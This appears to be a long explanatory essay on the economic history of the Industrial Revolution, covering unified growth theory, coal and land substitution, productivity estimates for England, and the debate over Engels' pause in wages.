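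The property-rights figures are a residual, like TFP in growth accounting. Jones assumed the 5% and inferred the rest from how fast population grew, rather than measuring them. Because world population grew slowly between 1600 and 1700, the simulation has no inventors and no new ideas in that period, even though Galileo and Newton were working then. The exercise shows that population growth alone fits the timing poorly and that something else must have made people more inventive, but it provides little evidence that property rights were responsible.

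### Schooling and smaller families

Technology can raise income per person permanently only if population growth stops absorbing the gains. In 2000, Oded Galor and David Weil built a model in which technical progress itself eventually causes this. The model became the core of unified growth theory, an attempt to explain stagnation, liftoff and modern growth with a single set of equations.

Parents in the model care about their own consumption and their children's total earning power, which is the number of children times each child's skills. While parents are poor, they must spend most of their time working to eat. Better technology frees some of that time, and they use it to raise more children, as Malthus argued. Once income is high enough, they spend a fixed share of their time on children, and extra income no longer makes families larger.

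Schooling takes up part of that time. Suppose parents devote 30% of their time to children and an unschooled child takes 15% of one parent's time. Each parent then raises two children, and population doubles every generation. If schooling adds another 15% per child, each parent raises one, and population stays constant.

Whether schooling is worth it depends on how fast technology is changing. In a village where nothing changes, children can learn what they need by watching their parents. When techniques change quickly, old skills lose their value and an educated person adapts more easily. The sequence is then:

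1. Population is small, technology improves slowly and schooling does not pay. Every improvement leads to more people.
2. As population grows, there are more inventors, and technical change gradually speeds up.
3. Past a certain speed, schooling begins to pay. Educated people also invent more, which speeds up change further.
4. For a while parents can afford both more children and some schooling. Population and income per person rise together.
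5. The return to schooling keeps rising, and parents choose fewer children and teach them better. Population growth falls, and most of the gains from technology now go to income per person.

*Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations* (Galor 2026) adds other forces that worked in the same direction. People lived longer, which made schooling a better investment. Child labour declined. Women's wages rose relative to men's, which made time spent on children more expensive. Galor cites evidence from seven countries, including England, China and Nigeria, that parents had fewer children and educated them more. He also argues that most of today's gap between rich and poor countries comes from differences in when this transition began. On this view, a lack of the frontier research described by Romer and by Aghion and Howitt was not the main obstacle for most countries.

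In the same tradition, Galor and Omer Moav argued in 2006 that factory owners had reason to pay taxes for other people's children to attend school, because machines and skills were complements. As capital accumulated, owners needed workers who could read instructions and maintain equipment, and an educated workforce raised the return on their capital. Workers were too poor to pay for enough schooling themselves, so owners gained from public schools. Galor and Moav found that support for the English education act of 1902 was higher among members of Parliament from counties with skill-intensive industry. Landowners had less to gain because farm work needed less schooling. Factory owners would also lose this reason to fund schools if their capital stopped needing skilled workers.

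The timing counts against schooling as a cause of the British liftoff. English families began to shrink in the 1870s, and school became compulsory in 1880, two generations after growth had picked up. In France, births began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before the country industrialized. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), as described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, compared 41 English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s and found that literacy explained little of where industry grew. The theory better explains why growth lasted. Without the fall in births, a larger population might have absorbed much of the gain, as it had after earlier bursts of invention.

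### Useful knowledge

The same county data show that industry grew where wages were low and many men had mechanical skills, such as those of blacksmiths, millwrights, toolmakers and watchmakers. This fits Joel Mokyr's theory that a small number of highly skilled people mattered more than the education of the average worker.

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which is about how nature behaves, and prescriptive knowledge, which is about how to do things. Before the eighteenth century, people made occasional large breakthroughs, such as the windmill, but they knew too little about nature to tell promising changes from hopeless ones, so no stream of small improvements followed. Improvement could continue once each kind of knowledge began to advance the other.

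In the 1840s, for example, Ignaz Semmelweis and Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that doctors were carrying disease to their patients. Neither could explain how, and offended colleagues rejected the idea. Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister supplied the explanation in the 1860s, and hygiene became standard practice little more than a decade later.

The Enlightenment spread across Europe, so it can't explain by itself why Britain came first. Mokyr credits Britain's unusually large supply of craftsmen who could build and improve what others had invented, and a Parliament that could overrule groups who stood to lose from new machines. He and Ralf Meisenzahl studied 759 British inventors and engineers born before 1830 and found that more than half had published through, or belonged to, scientific or technical societies. But only about 10% of those in textiles, where productivity grew fastest, had such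 ties. Forty percent of the whole group never took out a patent, which is a further reason for caution about Jones's emphasis on property rights.

In 2015, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested the same idea on France. They used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the main reference work of the French Enlightenment, to measure interest in science and technology in each city. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once French industrialization had begun. More literate cities were richer to begin with but did not grow faster. They also found, using a survey of French firms from the 1840s, that firms in areas with more subscribers were more productive, particularly in industries where technology was advancing. The *Encyclopédie* was expensive, and its buyers may have had money and connections that helped their cities in other ways. Even so, the contrast with literacy is hard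 to explain if only general education mattered.

In the research equation, Mokyr's account is about δ, the productivity of each researcher, while Kremer's is about L. The difference matters when comparing countries. China had many times Britain's population and led the world in technology until the fourteenth century, yet the liftoff happened in Britain. Kremer replies that ideas cross borders, so his equation applies to the world as a whole. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it is better at using the world's ideas, not because it has more inventors. This defence is reasonable, but it means the population loop can't explain why Britain was first.

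### A long acceleration or a single break

Kremer's account treats the Industrial Revolution as one stage of an acceleration under way since the Stone Age, while Mokyr's holds that the process itself changed. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to settle what the long-run figures show in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a hyperbolic equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, adding random shocks that, like wars and plagues, have effects lasting into later periods. Faster-than-exponential growth fitted well, and the Industrial Revolution was only moderately surprising given the earlier data. In the median projection, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman did not take this literally, but he concluded that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests. He also noted that recent growth had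 been slower than the equation implied.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, objected the same year that a one-off phase change fit the data equally well. Suppose growth was 0.05% a year until 1800 and 2% afterwards, with no acceleration in either period. Output and growth are both higher in the second period, so a regression of growth on output finds a strong positive relationship. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing whether growth was already rising well before 1800, but the figures for those earlier millennia are mostly guesswork.

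Kremer's population table, taken at face value, gives Garfinkel some support. In 4000 BC the population was 7 million, and it grew by 0.07% a year over the next thousand years. In AD 600 it was 200 million, and it grew by 0.05% a year over the next two centuries. If the growth rate were strictly proportional to population, it would have been almost thirty times higher than in 4000 BC. Kremer points to longer averages, which rise from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073% between then and 1600. But the rate only doubled while population grew more than a hundredfold. Economic historians have also measured no productivity growth in England before 1600.

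Garfinkel's other arguments do not depend on the old population figures. Growth in China before 1800 seems to have come largely from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and much less from better machines. Nearly all energy came from plants, directly or through animals, which held back output per person until people learned to use coal. The liftoff also began in one small region, which is hard to explain if the size of the world's population caused it.

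In the model by Koppl and colleagues, people invent by modifying existing goods or combining up to four of them, and each attempt has a small, fixed chance of success. Ten goods can be combined in 45 pairs and 210 sets of four, while a hundred goods give 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million sets of four. Progress is therefore imperceptible for a long time and then explodes. In this account, rulers who seize inventions can delay the explosion but not prevent it, and it is largely an accident that it happened in Britain. The model reproduces the long stagnation and sudden rise of world output without making invention depend on population. Kremer's model, in which invention does depend on population, reproduces the same pattern, so we can infer little about the cause from the shape of the curve.

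Garfinkel is right about the data. They don't rule out a long acceleration, and the isolated regions still give Kremer some support, but a date for infinite output deserves little weight if it comes from extending the curve.

### What idea-driven growth implies for incomes

In the semi-endogenous model, growth lasts as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that this explains both the acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and the steady growth since. While extra output supported a larger population, and so more people to come up with ideas, growth sped up. When families began to have fewer children as they got richer, extra output stopped feeding back into population, and growth settled to a rate that depends on population growth.

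Current growth is well above that rate. If technology grows 0.3 times as fast as research effort, a research workforce growing by 1% a year, in line with population, would raise productivity by only 0.3% a year. The rest of the growth has come from moving a larger share of workers into research, and that share cannot rise for ever. The table shows what happens after the share stops rising, for λ of 1, β of 3 and technology that starts at 1 and initially improves by 1% a year.

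| Number of researchers | Technology after 100 years | Growth after 100 years | Technology in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3% a year | 2.7 | 1% | no limit |
| Constant | 1.6 | 0.25% | no limit, but growth fades towards zero |
| Shrinks by 0.5% a year | 1.5 | 0.18% | never exceeds 1.9 |

With a constant population, progress therefore continues, but growth is no longer exponential. A shrinking population is worse, because the stock of ideas then approaches a ceiling. Birth rates are already below replacement in most rich countries and in China. More schooling, or more research in countries that now do little of it, could postpone the slowdown for decades. AI systems that do research could prevent it, because the number of researchers would no longer depend on births.

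These models usually predict a roughly stable labour share, with wages rising as fast as output per worker, because they treat better technology as labour-augmenting. This result doesn't follow from the non-rivalry of ideas. It comes from the production function, which economists chose partly because it reproduces Kaldor's facts. If new ideas mainly helped machines replace workers, ideas could drive growth just as much while labour's share fell.

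Even in the standard version, wages keep up with productivity only after population growth stops absorbing the gains. In Kremer's simple model, technology improves for thousands of years while the ordinary person's income does not rise.

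## Escaping the limits of land, from Hansen and Prescott to the 2025 estimates for England

In the population models of Kremer and of Galor and Weil, the supply of land is fixed and production always depends on it. Income rises only when ideas grow faster than population or when parents have fewer children. In other economists' models, production comes to need less land. Population growth then lowers wages less, so the same rate of invention raises living standards more.

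### Farms and factories

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, let people make the same good in two ways. A farm uses capital K, labour L and land Z, while a factory needs no land:

farm output = A × K^0.1 × L^0.6 × Z^0.3

factory output = B × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Hansen and Prescott set farm productivity, A, to grow by 0.09% a year to match population growth before 1800, and factory productivity, B, to grow by 1.2% a year to match income growth after 1945. They had no good data on early income shares, so the farm exponents are partly guesses.

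At first everyone farms. Population grows by 0.3% a year, just fast enough to absorb the improvement in farming, so the wage w and the rental price of capital r stay constant. To see when a factory would pay, suppose its owner has a budget of 1. With these exponents, the owner does best to spend 0.6 on labour and 0.4 on capital, which buys 0.6/w workers and 0.4/r units of capital. The factory is profitable if they produce more than they cost:

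B × (0.4/r)^0.4 × (0.6/w)^0.6 > 1

In units where w is 0.6 and r is 0.4, the condition becomes B > 1. If B starts at 0.5, a budget of 1 produces goods worth 0.5, so nobody builds a factory. The same budget produces 0.76 after 35 years and 1.15 after 70, by which time factories have begun to open. Since B keeps growing while w and r do not, the condition must eventually hold.

Farms and factories both spend 60% of their budgets on labour, so the wage does not affect the comparison between them. The comparison depends on the price of land relative to the price of capital. As population grows, rents rise and factories become more attractive, even though wages have not changed.

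In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, the share of labour and capital used on farms falls below 1% within three 35-year generations. Growth in output per worker rises towards 2% a year. Farms never close completely, because land has no other use and its rent falls until someone is willing to work it. Land loses most of its value relative to output, as it has in the United States, where the value of farmland fell from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 20% in 1950 and 9% in 1990.

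The model shows how steady progress can have a sudden effect, since no parameter changes at the moment of liftoff. But Hansen and Prescott assume this progress instead of explaining it, and in their model factory productivity improves for centuries before any factory is built. If they had assumed that factories improved only as fast as farms, income per worker would eventually grow by 0.15% a year instead of 2%. The model therefore belongs to both families of explanation, because replacing land allows technology to raise income per person, and the pace of new ideas determines how fast income rises.

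Hansen and Prescott suggest that policy could delay the change by keeping factory productivity low. They think this may be why the liftoff came in England rather than China, even though China may have had more useful knowledge.

### Research that removes a fixed factor

Peretto and Seater (2007), in *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change*, explain where the new technology comes from. Their production function is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where A is constant and L is the fixed factor, which they call labour but note could be land. Research raises α, the exponent on capital, so firms can produce with less of the fixed factor.

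Firms can still use the old method, which needs no capital at all. They divide the fixed factor between an old plant and an advanced one, and as capital accumulates they move more of it into the advanced plant. Capital there never becomes too plentiful for the land or labour it works with, so its returns do not diminish. As long as the old plant is running, total output is:

Y = A × [L + m × K], where m = α × (1 − α)^((1−α)/α)

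The value of m is 0.25 when α is 0.5, and 0.70 when α is 0.9. If α reaches 1, m is also 1, and capital produces output without the fixed factor.

Savings must fund both research and new capital. If people save enough, α reaches 1 in a finite time and research stops. The economy then approaches the AK model's growth rate, which is the saving rate times A, minus depreciation. With A at 0.35, a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, that is 2% a year. If people save too little, replacing worn-out capital eventually absorbs all their savings while α is still below 1, and growth ends. Unlike in Solow's model, the saving rate therefore determines whether a lasting liftoff happens.

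The old plant sets what the fixed factor earns, so its owners receive a constant amount per unit while everyone else's income grows. If the fixed factor is land, rents stay where they are and landowners' share of income shrinks towards zero. (If it is labour, the same happens to wages.)

In Romer's and Jones's models, growth lasts only as long as research does. In Peretto and Seater's model, investment alone can sustain growth once capital has replaced the fixed factor. However, they assume that raising α from 0.98 to 0.99 is no harder than raising it from 0.01 to 0.02. If the last steps were much harder, as Bloom's evidence on research would suggest, an economy might stop well short of full replacement.

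### Coal instead of woodland

The economic historian E. A. Wrigley gave the best-known account of how coal freed production from its dependence on land for fuel and fodder. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, quote his estimate that smelting 10,000 tons of iron took the wood from 100,000 acres. Wrigley also calculated that replacing the energy from English coal in 1800 would have required 11 million acres of woodland, a third of the country.

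Even if half of Britain had been woodland reserved for charcoal, ironmasters could have made at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year, according to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*. By 1850 they were making 2.5 million tonnes a year.

The table shows energy use in England and Wales in petajoules, from estimates by Wrigley that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) reproduce in *When Did Growth Begin?*

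| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and draught animals | 36 | 60 | 63 | 76 | 118 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Coal's share of the total | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Between 1700 and 1850 energy use rose elevenfold, and coal supplied 96% of the increase. But coal already provided half the total in 1700, twelve years before Thomas Newcomen built the first working steam engine. People then burned it for heat, so it had begun to save land long before steam engines could drive rotating machinery.

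Wrigley regarded coal as necessary for the Industrial Revolution but not sufficient. *Capital Substitution in an Industrial Revolution* (Staley and Berg, 2012) combines his argument with Hansen and Prescott's two sectors. In the model, people build capital goods from farm products, such as timber and horses, and industrial products, such as iron and engines. The elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of product starts low and rises slowly as people learn to replace one with the other. While the elasticity is below one, every machine or building needs some farm output, so slow progress in farming holds back the whole economy. Once it passes one, industry can build new capital mainly from its own products, and growth jumps.

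The size of the jump depends on learning from investment. In a simplified version of the model, wages grow at g/(1 − α − ξ), where g is the growth of knowledge, α is capital's exponent and ξ is the strength of learning. With g at 0.1% a year and ξ at 0.55, raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 raises wage growth from 0.29% to 2%. But wage growth would be only 1% with α at 0.35, and the formula gives infinity with α at 0.45, so the result matches modern growth closely because the numbers were carefully chosen. The threshold at an elasticity of one is more useful, because it shows how a gradual improvement in substitution could cause an abrupt liftoff.

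### Expensive labour and cheap coal

None of this explains why British firms were the first to mechanize. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argued that machines were profitable in Britain, but not yet elsewhere, because British labor was expensive and fuel was cheap. Suppose a machine costs 10 to buy and 1 a year to fuel, and does one person's work. If the yearly wage is 3, the owner gains 2 a year, a return of 20%. In a place where the wage is 2 and the fuel costs 2, the owner gains nothing. People in both places may understand the machine equally well, but buying one, or spending years inventing one, makes sense only in the first.

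According to Allen, an eighteenth-century labourer in London earned about four times the cost of bare subsistence, while workers in Beijing and Delhi earned little more than subsistence. Coal was very cheap near the mines of north-east England. Early Newcomen engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, so most of them pumped water out of coal mines, where the fuel was almost free. By the late nineteenth century the best engines needed less than a pound, and steam power had spread to places where coal was expensive.

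His best evidence is probably a French ironworks at Le Creusot, which opened in the 1780s to smelt iron with coke, a fuel made from coal. It had state money, modern furnaces and English experts, but it could not make iron cheaply enough to compete because charcoal was still inexpensive in France. In the 1830s, when charcoal cost more and furnaces had improved, new owners made the same works succeed. Because the works had English experts from the start, ignorance can't explain the delay.

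The evidence on wages is weaker. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider (2018) found that hand spinners, most of them women and children, earned little, and that their pay did not rise much before the spinning machines arrived. This is a serious objection to Allen's theory, because the most famous machines replaced hand spinning. Judy Stephenson (2017) argued that London building workers received 20–30% less than the usual figures, since contractors kept part of what customers paid. That matters less, because an investor would compare the price of a machine with the full cost of hiring people, including the contractor's cut.

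Other critics recalculated the return on the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine with many spindles. Allen had assumed that French spinners would use it to work fewer hours, but if they had used it to make more yarn, it would have been profitable in France too. The case for cheap coal therefore looks stronger than the case for high wages. High wages favour a machine only if it uses less labour than the method it replaces, which is why they matter in Allen's account but not in Hansen and Prescott's comparison of farms with factories.

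### Productivity from wages and population

Historians have good records of English wages and population, and much worse records of output, land and capital before 1700. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson found a way to estimate productivity from the good records. In the simplest version of their method, output depends on land and labour, and workers earn their marginal product:

wage = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

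If population grows by 1% and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about α%. Given α, we can work out how much of a change in wages comes from population. The rest comes from a change in productivity, A.

Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages began to rise even though there were more people.

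Estimating α is harder, because wages also affect population. A good harvest might raise wages and so lead to more births, which would hide the effect of crowding. The Black Death of 1348 helps avoid this problem because it cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. Wages rose by about 0.7% for every 1% fall in population. A separate estimate, which uses all six centuries and models births and deaths explicitly, gives similar results.

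The full model adds capital, with an exponent β. When population grows, extra workers make capital more productive, so people invest until its return is back where it was. This cushions the fall in wages. If the return on capital is constant, capital grows in step with output, and solving for the wage gives:

% fall in the wage for each 1% rise in population = α/(1 − β)

Before 1760 the estimates are 0.54 for α and 0.23 for β, which gives 0.54/0.77, or 0.70, in line with the Black Death.

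After 1760, data on wages and population are no longer enough to estimate productivity, because a higher wage at a given population could mean either that productivity has risen or that land has become less important. Bouscasse and colleagues separate the two using data on land rents and the capital stock. In a competitive economy, total rent divided by total wages equals land's exponent divided by labour's. Rents rose only modestly after 1760, while the workforce and the capital stock grew very fast, so land's exponent must have fallen. By 1860 it was 0.29, while capital's had risen to 0.35 and labour's had risen from 0.23 to 0.36.

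We can see what this means for wages by doubling the population while keeping productivity and the return on capital constant. With the old exponents, the wage is multiplied by 2^(−0.70), or 0.62, a fall of 38%. With those of 1860, the slope is 0.29/0.65, or 0.45, and the fall is 27%. England's population actually grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. By itself that would have cut wages by about 57% with the old exponents and 41% with the new ones. (The same pressure is Bouscasse and colleagues' explanation for the stagnation of wages in the early decades of industry.)

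Real wages rose over the period as a whole, so productivity growth must have more than offset the effect of crowding. The larger the effect of crowding in a model, the more productivity growth it takes to fit the data. The table gives estimated productivity growth per decade under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
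| Capital added, exponents fixed | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, exponents change after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Letting land become less important reduces the last figure from 16% to 5%, with a margin of error from 3% to 8%. (When exponents change, A depends on the units used to measure labour, so the last row uses an index that compares what successive decades' technologies would produce from the same inputs.) So about two-thirds of what a simpler model would count as productivity growth came from needing less land.

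This supports the substitution account, but it doesn't show that ideas were unimportant. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether the change is called productivity or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. On their estimates, much of the effect of new ideas came from loosening the constraint of land, and less from getting more output out of every input alike.

The exact exponents are uncertain. If the early ones were income shares, workers would have received less than a quarter of national income, which is hard to believe. Bouscasse and colleagues note that exponents and income shares are the same only if the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is one. At an elasticity of 0.66, a figure they take from other research, the slope of 0.70 in the simple model would imply a land share of 0.46. The method for the years after 1760 assumes an elasticity of one. If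 land and labour were instead gross complements, population growth would have raised land's share of income. The lag in rents would then imply an even greater fall in the need for land, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

The fall in land's importance also means that later progress raises wages more. The full model includes a weak version of Malthus's check on wages. After a plague, half the lost population took more than a century to return. Even if families had never become smaller, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold with land's old importance and 18-fold with its 1860 importance. Schooling and falling birth rates may therefore have been less essential to lasting growth than Galor and Weil's theory implies, although the wage increases would take centuries to complete.

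England escaped the limits of land more slowly than the economy in Hansen and Prescott's simulation, where farming almost disappears within about a century. A hundred years after 1760, land's exponent was still 0.29, close to the 0.3 that Hansen and Prescott assumed for farms before the liftoff.

The estimates also don't explain the earlier growth. Productivity most likely began to rise around 1600, before the Civil War of the 1640s and the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which many historians credit with securing property rights. It grew by about 2% a decade for two centuries, which is very slow by modern standards. Possible causes include printing, overseas trade and the sale of monastery lands. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

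### Why Clark's estimates differ

In an earlier productivity series for the same centuries, the economic historian Gregory Clark found that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. He used the method that Hsieh had applied to Singapore in 2002, but included land rents as well as wages and the return on capital. Bouscasse and colleagues instead find that productivity almost doubled between 1500 and 1850.

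In the working-paper version of *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) applied this method to their own data and got almost the same results as before, so the disagreement comes mostly from differences in the data.

Part of it came from an error in Clark's 2010 series, a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550 that he corrected in 2016. He also weighted each change by the previous period's income shares, although averaging the shares from the two periods is more accurate.

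The remaining gap comes from the rents, returns and income shares. Medieval landlords and tenants had complicated arrangements, so rents are hard to measure. In Clark's 2010 data, rents fall by 32% between 1250 and 1500, while in his 2016 data they rise by 45%. To calculate income shares, he assumed that 34% of the population worked 300 days a year throughout. Other research suggests that working days fell sharply after the Black Death and later rose well above their old level.

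Clark called the swings in his series inexplicable unless they were measurement error. Allen's separate estimate for farming, in which productivity rises by 162% between 1500 and 1850, also fits the newer series better than Clark's. A weakness of the newer series is that it assumes wages follow the marginal product of labour. If employers underpaid workers by a constant fraction, the results would not change. But if labour markets slowly became freer, some of the measured productivity growth would be better pay for the same work.

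### Testing the role of coal

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the falling importance of land mainly to coal and steam, but their data include neither. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke tested coal's role directly by comparing European cities at different distances from coalfields. In the published version (2021), they found no link between coal and city growth before 1750, but cities near coal grew substantially faster afterward.

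People might have searched for coal more thoroughly near growing cities, which would produce the same pattern. They therefore used distance to rocks from the Carboniferous era, when most of Europe's coal formed, since no city could influence where those rocks lay. In the 2014 version, they calculated that coal explained about 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900.

That is strong evidence that coal determined where industry grew, but weaker evidence about how much Europe grew in total, because some people and firms near the coalfields would otherwise have prospered elsewhere. City populations are also an imperfect measure of income.

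Some economic historians doubt that losing coal would have cost much. Clark and David Jacks calculated that Britain could have imported Baltic timber instead, at an extra cost of no more than 4% of GDP as late as the 1860s, although they conceded that the timber supply would have been under strain by then. Mokyr pointed out that fuel made up at most 4% of costs in Irish industries other than metalworking, so expensive coal can't have kept Ireland from industrializing.

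However, an input that makes up a small share of costs can still be important if it is hard to replace. Between 1875 and 1884, the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, and coal was a minor expense only because it was cheap. Whether Britain could have managed without coal depends on how much timber other countries could have supplied, and at what price. Clark and Jacks's view that it could have is plausible for 1800 but much less so for 1870.

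The timing is a bigger problem for steam than for coal. Nicholas Crafts found that steam added little to British productivity before 1830, as Kishtainy (2025) reports in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an International Monetary Fund article. The industries that used steam were still a small part of the economy, and firms needed time to reorganize work around the engines. By 1870 steam supplied 90% of the horsepower in British industry. Steam could have reduced the need for land in the last decades of Bouscasse and colleagues' data, but it can't explain much of a change that began in the 1760s.

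Coal burned for heat is a better candidate for the early decades. Imports are another, because they let England use other countries' land. A mill that spun American cotton could expand without taking English land from sheep or wheat, so English rents would have lagged behind wages and profits, as they did.

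## Who gained from the Industrial Revolution: wages, profits and rents

As production came to need less land, landowners' share of British national income fell from about 22% in 1770 to 9% in 1860. Economic historians largely agree on that fall, but they disagree about who received the difference. In 1845, Friedrich Engels wrote that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) uses his name for the decades around 1800, when British output per worker grew but real wages hardly did.

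Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%. Carl Benedikt Frey's book *The Technology Trap* (2019) treats the first period as a warning about AI. Whether the period supports that warning depends on why wages lagged and whether they lagged as much as Allen thought.

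### Wages that wait for capital

Allen started from Solow's model and made two changes. He added land, T, so that output is Y = f(AL, K, T), where A is labour-augmenting technology. He also let saving come only from property income, because household budgets of the time show that workers on average saved nothing:

investment = 0.20 × profits + 0.14 × rents

In Lewis's model, too, profits fund growth, but wages stay low because farms have surplus labour. Allen thought Britain had too little surplus labour for this model to fit. Only 36% of British workers were in farming in 1801, compared with 75–80% in the countries Lewis described, and British wages were already high by world standards.

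In Allen's model, wages stagnate because capital is scarce. He used a translog production function, a flexible formula in which income shares can change over time, and chose its parameters to reproduce the shares of 1770 and 1860. These parameters imply an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of only about 0.2. Allen found this plausible because much investment went into houses and streets for growing towns, and each new job required roughly the same amount of this investment. Most industries also had little choice of technique. For example, English weavers in the 1760s used much the same looms as Indian weavers, who earned far less.

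With an elasticity this low, better technology can at first reduce wages. Consider an example without land, in which capital earns a quarter of income. If technology makes each worker 10% more effective and nobody adds capital, output rises by 7%, the return on capital rises by 40% and the wage falls by 4%. With capital fixed, the wage falls whenever the elasticity is smaller than capital's share of income. If capital then also grows by 10%, its return goes back to its original level and the wage ends up 10% above where it started.

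The high return on capital leads to more investment, which makes up the shortage of capital. Under Allen's saving rule, the investment rate is 6.7% when profits and rents each take 20% of income, and 9.2% when profits take 40% and rents 10%. The shift of income to capitalists therefore funds more investment, which eventually ends the shift. In Allen's data, the return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of income rose from 20% to over 40%, and labour's fell from about 60% to around half.

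Allen then changed one condition at a time. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. When he kept the population constant, wages rose almost as fast as output, with no pause, because investment no longer had to equip a growing workforce. Population grew just as fast after 1860, but wages rose then because capital had caught up.

The model also reproduces the timing of wage growth. Its wages stay flat until about 1840 and then rise, as they do in Allen's historical series, even though he gave it no data on income shares between 1770 and 1860. This is a real test of the mechanism, but not of the low elasticity, which Allen inferred from the change in shares between those two years. If labour's share did not fall, the main evidence for the low elasticity disappears.

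### Wages in bread and wages in cloth

Crafts (2020) replied in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that labour's share had changed little. He kept Allen's wage data but used newer estimates of British output by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, which include a yearly price index for everything the economy produced.

A real wage can be money wages divided by consumer prices, which shows what workers can buy, or money wages divided by the price of output, which shows what workers cost their employers. Suppose a worker makes 10 yards of cloth a day, which sell for 10 pence each, and earns 60 pence, enough for 10 loaves of bread. Labour's share is 60%. A new machine then doubles output to 20 yards, and competition halves the price to 5 pence. The cloth still sells for 100 pence and the worker still earns 60, so labour's share has not changed. The wage now buys twice as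 much cloth, but still only 10 loaves if the price of bread is unchanged.

Labour's share therefore depends on the second kind of real wage:

labour's share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Allen had no yearly price index for output, so he used consumer prices. Output prices and consumer prices diverged because Britain exported cotton cloth, which was quickly becoming cheaper, while its workers spent much of their pay on food. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by 44%. Some of the gain from British machines therefore went to foreign customers rather than to British workers or their employers.

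In Crafts's figures, all three series start at 100 in 1770.

| Year | Output per worker | Wage at consumer prices | Wage at output prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

Workers' living standards fell behind output per worker, but by much less than in the usual comparison. By 1840 output per worker had risen 1.6 times as much as wages adjusted for consumer prices, whereas Frey's figures, taken from Allen, give a ratio of 3.8. Wages adjusted for output prices nearly kept up with output per worker. Crafts also found that Allen's method gives output growth of 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. Crafts estimated labour's share by taking Allen's value for 1800 and applying the formula to later years.

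| Estimate | Labour's share, 1800 | 1840 | 1860 | Capital's share, 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 56% | 49% | 44% | 26% | 39% | 47% |
| Crafts | 56% | 59% | 60% | 26% | 28% | 31% |
| Clark | 58% | 65% | 65% | 25% | 25% | 27% |

Crafts finds that labour's share fell from 61% in 1770 to 56% in 1800, but the fall came before the decades Engels wrote about and was soon reversed. On his figures, the main feature of the period is slow productivity growth. Total factor productivity rose by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, so there was little for anyone to gain.

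His series is not very precise. Labour's share jumps from 59% in 1840 to 65% in 1850 and falls back to 60% in 1860, which is more likely to be measurement error than a real change. To address the point about prices, Allen repeated his calculation in money terms, which requires no price index, using national income estimates based partly on tax records. Labour's share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But Allen's later work agrees better with Crafts. In 2019 he estimated income shares from social tables, in which contemporaries had listed the number of families in each class and what they earned. Labour received 56.6% of income in both 1798 and 1846.

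### More workers on the same land

Between 1730 and 1800, building workers' real wages fell slightly even though productivity was growing. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this stagnation to population growth, which left less land per worker and offset much of the gain from better technology.

Crafts gives population a similar role. Population growth rose from 0.36% a year in 1700–1770 to 1.13% in 1770–1820. He calculates that before industrialization, growth this fast would have cut wages by about 25% over fifty years. Instead, wages rose by 12% in 1770–1820, which he considers a good result.

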